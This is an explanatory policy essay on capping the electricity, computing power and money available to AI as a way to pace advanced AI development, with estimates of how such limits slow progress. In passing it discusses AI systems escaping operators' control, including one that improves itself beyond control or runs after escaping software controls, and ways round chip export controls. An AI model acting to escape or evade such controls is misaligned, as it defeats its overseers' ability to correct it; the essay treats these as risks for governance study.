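# Limiting AI systems' access to electricity, computing power and money as a way to slow or bound the transition to advanced AI

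## What would be limited, and why these three resources

A resource limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a binding cap on the electricity, computing power or money that an AI system, a company or a country may use for AI. Some researchers propose such caps as a way to slow the development of advanced AI, or to require a human decision before each further step. Developers cannot reliably predict what an AI model will do by examining its inner workings. But every model runs on chips, the chips need electricity, and both cost money. Whoever controls one of these supplies can hold an AI project at its present size without understanding how the model works.

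In its simplest form, the proposal is a ration. An AI project gets a set amount of chips, electricity or money, and must ask a person or public body for more. The ration is meant to create points where someone has to decide whether a project may grow, in a process that might otherwise continue without human decisions, particularly if AI systems take over the work of designing their successors. For this to work, the ration has to be tight enough to limit growth, and whoever controls the supply has to be able to refuse. There must also be no easy way to grow without asking. This is harder to arrange, because researchers keep finding methods that get more capability out of the same chips, and projects can use those methods without permission.

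Compute, short for computing power, is the amount of calculation available to an AI system or used by it. Training makes or improves a model by processing a huge amount of text and other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs get better. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a job. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands. Inference still took the larger share of the world's AI compute when they wrote, because companies run so many copies at once. A limit on compute would therefore strongly constrain training and mass deployment, but would barely affect the use of a single stolen or downloaded copy.

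### One system, one company, or everyone

People who argue about resource limits often have different targets in mind, and an argument that works for one target can fail for another.

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, on 64 chips with a budget of $10,000 a month. A limit on that one system means that it cannot rent more chips or exceed its budget until an employee agrees. The company sets the limit and can change it at any time. The limit guards against the agent gathering resources nobody meant it to have, but it doesn't restrict a larger model that the same company may be training.

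A regulator would enforce limits on a company. The law might cap the computation that goes into any one model, or the share of the company's chips used for capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more capable) rather than for safety research or serving customers. These limits aim to slow the company's progress, and their obvious weakness is that they would not bind a competitor outside the regulator's reach.

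A national or global limit caps the total stock of chips or the total power that AI may use. A global limit leaves no competitor outside it, but rival governments have to agree to it. Unless someone also decides how to divide the chips or power among users, the limit restricts a hospital's use of AI as well as an AI laboratory's.

A limit at one level, such as a country's total AI chips, does little to limit chip use at another, such as a single company or AI system. If a country has a million chips, split evenly among ten companies, and the total is frozen, one company can still buy four of the others and go from 100,000 chips to 500,000. Within that company, one system can go from 1,000 chips to all 500,000. If each system is instead capped at 1,000 chips and the total is not frozen, the enlarged company can run 500 such systems at once, and the cap does not stop it from buying chips for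 500 more.

The word "pacing", now common in this debate, applies to the wider targets. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean moderating when AI systems above a given capability level arrive in a jurisdiction, which may be the United States alone or many countries together. Pacing a whole industry and limiting what individual systems can spend are separate measures, and either can be done without the other.

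### From stunting to pacing

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how people could control a single machine far more capable than themselves. One family of methods, capability control, limits what the machine can do and includes a method he called stunting. *Superintelligence 13*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, summarises stunting as limiting the AI's capabilities, for instance by restricting the information it gets. A participant's list of Bostrom's methods also includes limits on processing speed and memory, which in practice means running the system on slow or small hardware.

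Bostrom recognized that a system limited enough to be safe may be too weak to be worth running, while one strong enough to be useful may be able to improve itself out of its operator's control. Restricting information may also fail, since a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little. According to the reading group's notes, any limit on a single system has another problem, because somebody less careful will build an unlimited one and the limited one will fall behind. On that view, stunting, like a slowdown of AI research, only gives people time to find a better solution. I think that roughly describes what any ration can do, though according to the same notes a constrained AI might be useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation.

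The same instalment quotes a review by the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had given too little attention to crude options such as shutting down the power station that supplies the machine. This is the most direct way to limit electricity. It works if the AI runs in one known place and has no other source of power, but neither condition is guaranteed.

Ten years after Bostrom's book, Sastry and colleagues turned to the industry as a whole. They started from the things that go into an AI model, namely data, algorithms, compute and skilled people, and asked which of them a government could actually govern. Their answer was compute, for four reasons:

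- Detectability: an outsider can find large amounts of it, because the chips fill industrial buildings with heavy cooling and power equipment.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip's capacity is finite, so one user's calculation displaces another's.
- Quantifiability: inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed.
- Supply chain concentration: very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

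Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four criteria. They rated algorithms low on detectability and excludability, and only medium on the other two. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and they cite the American government's failure in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. They rated skilled people low on quantifiability, and civil liberties also rightly restrict what a state may do to them. They rated finished models low on both detectability and quantifiability. This is a large part of why they want rules on development as well as on use, since a thief can copy a finished model and run it in secret.

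The paper cautions that being able to govern compute does not make it wise to do so, and warns that such governance could threaten privacy and concentrate power in a few hands. It also warns that small specialised models may be dangerous while using little compute, so a ceiling on large projects would not catch them.

By the summer of 2026, employees of frontier AI companies were themselves asking for a way to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published that July, lists 1,171 of them as signatories in one version, and the count had reached 1,324 by early August (Willison 2026). They include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. The signatories write that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They argue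 that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter requests the ability to slow down. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, it does not call for a stop or a pause. It also does not mention chips, electricity or money. OpenAI and Anthropic both responded warmly. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI hoped to contribute to government-led work and that Anthropic welcomed the agreement on the need for such tools. Supporting the development of these tools commits a company to little, and is weaker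 evidence that it would let someone else decide when to use them. In September, a group of state lawmakers went further in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), calling on the laboratories to agree immediately among themselves on a framework for pacing.

### Four tests for three resources

The table applies Sastry and colleagues' tests to compute, electricity and money, three resources through which the missing tools might work. The compute ratings are theirs. They did not rate electricity or money, so the ratings for those two are judgements that a reader may want to adjust.

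| Test | Electricity | Compute | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider find it? | High for large sites: substations and cooling plant show on satellite images and in permits. Poor for small ones. | High: tens of thousands of chips need an industrial building, though an owner could hide one underground or inside another plant. | Medium: listed companies publish their capital spending, but usually not how much of it goes to training rather than serving customers. |
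| Can somebody withhold it? | Medium: a utility can refuse or cut a connection, but the operator may have generators on site. | High: the holder of a chip can simply deny access, and two users cannot have the same capacity at once. | Low to medium: a state can block payments or investments, but one lender's money is as good as another's. |
| Can somebody measure it? | High: meters already do. The reading does not reveal what the chips were calculating. | High: chips have known speeds, and an auditor can add up the calculation. | High for the sum, low for its meaning: the calculation that a dollar buys changes every year. |
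| Do few suppliers control it? | Low: every country generates power, from many fuels and through many firms. | High: one company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, on machines that only ASML builds. | Medium: a few companies do most of the spending, but many investors and governments could replace them. |

Compute is the best of the three resources to limit, mainly because its supply chain is so concentrated. A government could start rationing advanced chips by dealing with a handful of firms, whereas rationing electricity for AI would involve every utility and gas turbine on its territory. This advantage may not last, since other countries could build their own chip industries, but Sastry and colleagues note that the key machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

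Unlike chips, electricity already has a system of meters, permits and connection rules that determines who gets how much power and when. The major gap in that system is behind-the-meter power, which a site generates for itself instead of drawing from the public grid.

Money looks the weakest of the three, but it is the resource that an individual AI system is most likely to handle directly, and the industry's spending is too large to overlook. Four companies (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, up from $224 billion the year before, according to Quartz (2026). Increased spending also explains much of the growth in compute. Sastry and colleagues report that from 2010 to early 2023, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, while the price-performance of the chips doubled only every two to two and a half years.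 Over two years, then, training compute grew about sixteenfold, while the amount of compute a dollar could buy at most doubled, so spending on a training run must have grown at least eightfold. If investors had held budgets flat, most of the growth in training compute would not have happened.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has no power to demand information, so its work is a fair test of how easily outsiders can detect data centres, the buildings that house the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding them through news, company announcements and satellite images, then estimating their size with the help of permits and company disclosures. The largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and construction on that scale is hard to conceal.

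However, Epoch's database covers only part of the total. Epoch counts in H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different chips as multiples of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. In *Largest AI Data Center*, it estimates that the sites in its database held 5.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, or 26% of the 20.2 million that manufacturers had sold through 2025. Epoch looked for the largest sites first and thinks it has missed few of them, so the remainder is probably mostly in smaller ones. This gap may not matter much for a limit aimed at giant training runs, but it matters a lot for a limit on a country's total. The 20.2 million figure comes from sales, and counting chips as they leave the supplier catches far more of them than looking for the data centers that house them.

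Because the three resources rise and fall together, each can be used to check the others. A company that declares 100,000 H100s but draws enough power for 300,000 would need to explain the difference.

### From megawatts to calculations

Checks of that kind need a way to convert electricity use into an estimate of compute. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures a total, like litres of water, and FLOP/s (operations per second) measures a rate, like litres per second. A limit on training is naturally set in FLOP, and a limit on how fast a system may run is set in FLOP/s.

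Take a site with one gigawatt (a million kilowatts) for its computing equipment, filled with H100s. Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kW for a server with eight of the chips, or about 1.3 kW per chip, before networking, storage and cooling. Allow a tenth more for networking and storage, and each chip needs about 1.4 kW. The steps are then:

1. 1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 700,000 chips.
2. Each chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a common number format in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of the maximum.
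3. 700,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole site.
4. 10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or about six weeks.

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter by the physicist Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a starting ceiling of 10²⁷ total FLOP for any one model and a rate limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The answer depends on the assumptions. If the gigawatt must also power the cooling, it can run fewer chips. Epoch's rule of thumb is that a whole site draws 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment. Calculating at 8-bit precision, which uses shorter and less exact numbers, raises the total. Epoch lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at that precision, nearly twice the figure above. Newer chips also do more calculation per watt. The last row assumes a threefold gain purely to illustrate the effect.

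| One gigawatt of | Chips | Site's rate, FLOP/s | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit | 700,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 6 weeks |
| H100s, 16-bit, cooling included in the gigawatt | 510,000 to 595,000 | 2.0 to 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 7 to 8 weeks |
| H100s, 8-bit | 700,000 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 3 weeks |
| A hypothetical chip with three times the H100's 16-bit calculation per watt | depends on the chip | 8.4 × 10²⁰ | 2 weeks |

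A megawatt limit allows more computation as chips become more efficient, unless someone keeps lowering it. Chip efficiency doesn't affect a limit in FLOP, but better algorithms still get more out of each operation.

Data centers with a gigawatt of power capacity already exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest one operating in November 2026, Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site, has a capacity of about 1,037 MW for computing equipment alone. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The site may draw less than its capacity at any given moment. Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which here is a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 MW. A site of that size does not necessarily work on a single model, because its operator can divide it among many jobs and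 customers.

In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave as an example of a large AI supercomputer an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s that needed a little over 25 MW, about a fortieth of New Carlisle's power. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Even using only H100s at 16-bit precision, a site of that size could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about eighteen days.

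## How much a limit on power or compute slows AI progress

Halving a laboratory's compute would probably slow its research by less than half. Researchers would drop their least promising experiments first and run some of the others at a smaller scale. The simplest model that allows for this makes research speed rise with compute raised to some power:

speed = C^a

Here C is a project's compute, and both C and speed are expressed as fractions of what they would have been without the limit. If a is 1, halving the compute halves the speed, and if a is 0, compute has no effect on speed.

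An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, according to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a post from the research organisation Forethought. If speed is proportional to compute raised to the power a, this estimate gives 10^a = 5, so a is about 0.70.

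| Compute left after the cut | Research speed | Time to do one year's research |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.93 | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 0.62 | 1.6 years |
| 25% | 0.38 | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 0.20 | 5 years |
| 1% | 0.04 | 25 years |

The value a = 0.70 is a judgement about a future in which AI systems do most of the research, and nobody has measured it. Forethought uses it to estimate how much faster progress would be with more compute. Using it to estimate how much a cut would slow a laboratory that still depends on human researchers is a further extrapolation. The estimate is also sensitive to the value chosen. With a = 0.4, a tenth of the compute would leave 40% of the speed, compared with 20% when a = 0.70.

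### How efficiency wears down a fixed ceiling

A fixed limit on power or compute becomes less restrictive over time, even if it starts as a deep cut. Suppose a government limits a laboratory to 100 megawatts. Each year the laboratory can replace old chips with new ones that do more calculation per watt. Its researchers also improve algorithmic efficiency by finding methods that achieve the same capability with less calculation. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some starting date.

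Let calculation per watt grow h-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency g-fold. A cut to 1/k of the original power leaves effective compute at 1/k of its old level, and after t years it stands at (hg)^t / k. It is back where it began when (hg)^t = k, so:

t = ln(k) / ln(hg)

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year while their power needs doubled, so performance per watt grew about 1.25-fold a year. If better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given result threefold each year, a laboratory whose power is cut tenfold would be back at its starting point after about 1.7 years. If they reduce it sixfold each year, recovery would take about 1.1 years.

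Even when it regains its starting point, it is behind where it would otherwise have been. If it would have doubled its power every year, then with g = 3 its effective compute would have grown 7.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold. It is 1.7 years behind when it regains its starting point, and it loses about four more months with every further year under the ceiling. A fixed ceiling therefore delays progress but does not hold capability at any particular level.

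Much depends on g, and researchers disagree about it widely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates:

| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run an open model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, inferred from prices | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
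| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| The part of language-model training gains that works at any scale | 1.1-fold | none given |

He gave the first estimate half the weight because it measures the efficiency of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support. The pooled figure is about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list two higher estimates, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, which cover the whole process of building a model rather than only its first stage of training. A g of 3 is therefore near the middle of the evidence and 6 is towards the top, but the evidence doesn't rule out 1.5 or 10. A tenfold cut would take 3.7 years to make up at a g of 1.5 and eleven months at a g of 10.

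### Better algorithms also take compute to find

The formula assumes that researchers keep finding better algorithms at the same rate after losing nine-tenths of their compute. That is unlikely, because they test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

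In a rough estimate based on the C^a model, cutting compute to a tenth would initially slow algorithmic progress to a fifth of its previous rate. Progress would then speed up slowly as better chips did more computation with the same power.

| Algorithmic gain per year before the cut | Time to make up a tenfold cut, progress unaffected | Time if progress slows with a = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.7 years | 6.4 years |
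| 2.5-fold | 2.0 years | 4.7 years |
| 3-fold | 1.7 years | 4.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | 0.9 years | 2.9 years |

The times in the last column may be too long. If AI systems do the research, a better algorithm lets the same chips run more of those systems, so research speeds up again sooner. At g = 3, the time falls from 4.3 years to 3.3 if research speed depends on effective rather than physical compute. That is still almost twice the 1.7 years that the simple formula gives.

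Some evidence suggests that progress in training methods also depends on compute. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the gain from better methods appears only in large models. The researchers retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, and extrapolated the results to the scale of the largest models. Tadepalli reports that, of the 6,930-fold gain in efficiency they found from 2012 to 2023, changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 2,700-fold. The remaining changes multiplied efficiency by only about 2.6, so a developer confined to small models would have gained little from a decade of published discoveries. The paper concludes that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress", since they hinder both the discovery and the use of efficient methods.

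An earlier statistical study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found otherwise. It concluded that newer methods' effect on how steeply performance improves with scale was negligible next to gains that apply at every scale. The retraining evidence deserves more weight on this point, because retraining a model with and without an innovation isolates the innovation's effect, while a statistical fit to published models has to infer it. However, the retraining evidence relies on extrapolation to sizes that the researchers did not train.

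*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that if progress depends on scale, new algorithms may add much more capability at a large fixed compute budget than at a small one. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only while A is below T, so if T is fixed, capability cannot exceed T².

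They also give a reason to doubt that a freeze would work so neatly. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they had ever larger computers. Under a lasting limit, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small computers, as university laboratories already do. On this account, a limit would slow algorithmic progress most in its first years, before researchers adapted.

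*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that AI progress depends strongly on compute growth. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecast multiplies future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Halving compute growth would stretch that to 262 days, so going from one-day tasks to 16-day tasks would take almost three years instead of a year and a half. Taken literally, the formula also implies that horizons would stop growing if compute did. The delay is longer for more distant milestones and for higher standards of reliability.

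### Compute or researchers

These models reflect a dispute about whether the bottleneck in AI research is skilled labour or compute for experiments. If it is labour, a company that loses chips can carry on by hiring more people or putting AI systems to work, but if it is compute, extra researchers would mostly wait for their turn on the machines.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a firm replaces one input with another as their relative prices change. Inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, adding more of one input is useless without more of the other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity for compute and labor from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using changes in each company's compute per employee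 as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

Two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour give opposite answers. The first treats each unit of research compute as equally useful whatever the size of the models. It gives an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and labour look like good substitutes. The second counts experiments at close to the size of the company's largest models, because a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. It gives −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model used, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and large experiments perfect complements.

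The results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to researchers' wages. Raw compute became much cheaper, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as one would expect if compute can replace some of the researchers' work. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at that scale became more expensive. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

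The second account fits better with how AI research works, but the data behind it are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a one-to-three ratio of research to training compute from a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which is the quantity the second method is about. The ratio also conflicts with the later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute. If the true ratio was constant, getting its value wrong would do no harm, but if it drifted over the ten years, it could spoil both results, as the paper acknowledges.

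The two answers differ less in what they imply for a limit on compute than they seem to. If labour were a good substitute for compute, a company could get round the limit by hiring human researchers, who do not run on chips. But once AI researchers do most of the research, a ceiling on total compute restricts both them and their experiments, because both need chips. The elasticity then determines whether efficiency gains alone could produce ever faster progress on a fixed stock of chips.

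Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether that is happening now. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that needs no growth in staff or compute, is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

1. How much algorithmic efficiency rises for each proportional increase in research effort. They put this at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
2. How much research effort rises for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests of AI models.
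3. How many points the index rises for each proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5.

The second quantity would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. For comparison, the economists used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that its Claude models made them four times as productive. The models had improved by 16 points over the period, which works out at about 9% a point. That is below the threshold, even though the economists think the survey figure is very likely too high. They add that the true number has probably been rising.

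Below the threshold, algorithmic progress continues under a freeze but keeps slowing down. This is a further problem for the erosion formula, because the historical values of g come from years when research effort was roughly tripling each year. In the simplest case, where the same effort adds the same absolute amount of efficiency each year and AI gives no extra help, a ninefold gain that used to take two years would take more than seven.

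Tadepalli is less confident that progress would fizzle out. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research a chip yields on those tasks, and finds that both must improve fast enough for an acceleration to sustain itself with compute fixed. In his central estimates, the first improves easily fast enough and the second only just does, with a return of 1.07 against a threshold of 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this share is not a probability. His model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, the bottleneck most likely to make a ceiling work, so I think 49% is too high for a world in which large experiments matter. Still, a regulator could not rely on a freeze in chips to keep research slow indefinitely. By his estimate, learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether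 an acceleration occurs, more than learning everything else in the model.

### Diminishing returns to scale

Besides affecting the pace of research, a limit restricts the size of the models that a company can train, but this may reduce their performance only slightly. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that models trained on modest budgets will eventually perform nearly as well as the best ones, because each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the one before.

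They start from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs. It relates compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the total FLOP used in training, and 1.7 is the floor on loss, however much compute is used. Cutting C tenfold raises the part of the loss above the floor by about 43%. That part is already small at 10²⁷ FLOP, so cutting compute to 10²⁶ FLOP raises the total predicted loss only from 1.77 to 1.80. Runs of this size are well beyond the data behind the formula, so the exact figures are unreliable.

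Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with one whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold. The gap between their models widens at first, peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the richer developer's budget keeps growing exponentially. Under an older scaling law, in which returns diminish more slowly, the gap peaks after about ten years.

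If this is right, a ceiling on training runs would delay advanced AI less than its supporters hope, though it would also be a smaller sacrifice for whoever accepts it than one might fear. It would do little to stop small developers from reaching capabilities that large ones already have.

However, a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in usefulness. Gundlach and colleagues found that when a task requires several correct answers in a row, the richer developer's advantage lasts longer. Their evidence from actual models is mixed. On a general knowledge test, models that are cheap to run have been catching up with the best models, but a comparison by model size, which the researchers used as a rough proxy for training compute, was inconclusive and if anything suggested a constant or growing gap. Much recent progress has come from models that learn by trial and error or from data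 they generate themselves, rather than by imitating a fixed body of human text. The researchers are also unsure whether the argument covers this kind of training.

This model is also in tension with the work on scale-dependent algorithms, some of it by the same researchers. The poorer developer keeps up in the model only because algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year for everybody. Cunningham and colleagues report that the retraining study found gains of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At the small-scale rate, the poorer developer would take longer to close the gap and might never close it.

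### What chip export controls show

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. These restrictions are the closest thing to a real trial of a compute limit, because they have held back one group of capable developers while others carried on.

One such group, the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported in December 2024 that its language model DeepSeek-V3 performed comparably to leading American models of the time. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with the first rules. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek estimated would cost $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, which may use most of the compute, as the split of OpenAI's compute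 suggests.

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to 2025, Chinese models reached a given score on its capabilities index an average of seven months after American models. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

Under the C^a model, a country with less compute than the leader should fall further behind each year instead of keeping a steady lag. In the plan that Forethought discusses, the United States has 80% of the world's AI compute and China has 8% before any agreement between them. With a tenth of the leader's compute, an isolated country would do research at a fifth of the speed and fall almost ten months further behind every year. A country that stays seven months behind is moving at the same speed as the leader. The most likely explanation is that it does not have to discover everything itself. It can read published research, study released models and copy an approach once someone else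 has shown that it works.

Developers have also had ways around the controls. Smugglers brought some restricted chips into China, and Chinese companies could rent others in foreign data centres. They could also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This gives a developer some of the benefit of the compute used to train the stronger model, without having that compute itself. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models.

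For these reasons, the seven-month lag is weak evidence of how much a limit on everyone would slow progress. If the leaders were also short of chips, there would be no faster developer to copy, so the slowdown could be much greater. The lag is more relevant to a limit on only one country or company, and it suggests that such a limit would achieve less.

### When a delay is worth most

A six-month delay is more useful at some points than at others. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof calls the most valuable time for a delay a critical window, when AI capabilities are close enough to a danger for people to study it properly but still short of it. For the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, this might be when models can help with safety research and show early forms of the problem. For unemployment, it might begin when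 the first jobs disappear and governments have a reason to prepare.

On this view, a limit should lengthen the time spent inside the window, whereas a short pause beforehand only postpones the window. Suppose capability doubles every four months and the window spans two doublings, so it lasts eight months. A six-month pause before the window leaves it eight months long, or shorter if developers rush through it with chips and methods they accumulated during the pause. Halving the rate of progress inside the window extends it to sixteen months.

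The earlier figures for a frozen power supply give a rough idea of how much time a ceiling could add. Suppose a window covers a hundredfold increase in effective compute. If power doubles every year, a project crosses it in about 2.3 years. If power is frozen throughout and algorithms still improve threefold a year, it takes about 3.5 years, or longer if the freeze also slows the search for better algorithms.

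Nobody can be sure where a window begins, and different risks may have different windows. felipecalerof therefore favours limits that regulators can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in, and would start them before the window. Limits on research compute must start early because running fewer experiments today leads to weaker models only after a delay. However, spending longer in the window gives thieves more time to steal a powerful model, and the extra time is wasted if nobody uses it to prepare.

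He accepts that a complete pause can still be the better choice if the danger arrives suddenly rather than gradually, or if there are no reliable warning signs to guide decisions. It may also be the only option if the necessary preparation would take more time than any slowdown could provide.

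## Electricity: connection, metering and disconnection

To tighten or loosen a limit as evidence comes in, regulators need a supply that somebody already controls day to day. Electricity is such a supply, and an authority could set AI-related conditions at each stage from a data centre's first request for power to its disconnection.

The argument for limiting AI systems' access to electricity is that it adds another layer of protection. Safety tests may miss a dangerous ability, competition may lead a company to weaken its promises, and smugglers may get round chip controls. Power lines, breakers and fuel deliveries have weaknesses too, but mostly different ones. An AI system that had escaped its operators' software controls would still need power, cooling and staff wherever it was running. Having to secure those might delay it, which would give people more time to notice.

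Supporters of using electricity controls to limit AI concede that the approach has several weaknesses. Energy regulators may have no legal power over what computers calculate, and may not want it. Companies could lobby until the thresholds are too high or the penalties too small to matter. A government could use the information it collects for surveillance, or to favour one company over another. Electricity controls are also weak against AI that runs at small, hidden or foreign sites.

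### From the first request to switch-on

Suppose a company wants 300 MW for a new site. It tells the local utility how much power it needs and when, and engineers study whether the lines and power stations can handle the load. An authority could also ask at this stage whether the site will do training, inference or ordinary cloud computing, who its main customers are, what backup power it will have, and which services would stop if the site shut down.

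Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, already classifies some customers by what they use their computers for, with a separate category for businesses that use at least 50 kW of installed capacity to mine or maintain a cryptocurrency. It can refuse an incomplete or incorrect request. If it discovers within five years of switching on the power that a customer declared another use but is mining, different cost obligations apply.

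Regulators' questions to data centre companies achieve little if the companies can ignore them. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the state's utility regulator asked 377 data centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied. A company has a much stronger reason to answer if it can't get power until it does.

Utilities often wait for an inspector to approve a building's wiring before they connect it. They could similarly wait for an AI authority to check and approve a site's declared use, security and shutdown procedures, since grid engineers cannot judge whether an AI model is safe. This requires an AI authority with the power to inspect, which an energy law alone does not create.

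The next decision is how much power the site gets and how soon. Singapore allocates new data centre capacity through a government competition, with at least 200 MW on offer and possibly more for projects that use new forms of green energy. Ireland's regulator requires new data centres to bring new renewable generation and generation that can run on demand. A government could use a similar process to give the 300 MW applicant 100 MW at first and make the other 200 MW depend on a later review. The government could then decide whether to allow the expansion, although the company could still get more from its first 100 MW with better chips and algorithms.

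The contract also specifies whether the supply is firm, which the utility must normally deliver at all times, or interruptible, which it may reduce under agreed conditions, often in return for a lower price or an earlier connection. Hydro-Québec can make cryptocurrency miners cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Even if Hydro-Québec used all 300 hours, a site that otherwise ran at full power would lose only about 3% of its yearly electricity. Terms like these could help in an emergency, but they would hardly slow AI research. A permanently lower maximum would be a simpler way to slow it than repeated interruptions.

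### Once the site is running

A utility's meter shows whether a site stays within its allowance. The European Union requires data centres with more than 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report their energy use, water use and waste heat every year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a US bill that would require annual environmental reports from AI data centres above 50 MW. Neither measure covers which models a site trains. An authority interested in AI could add questions about new chips, large new customers and extra generators, since a site can become much more capable without changing its connection.

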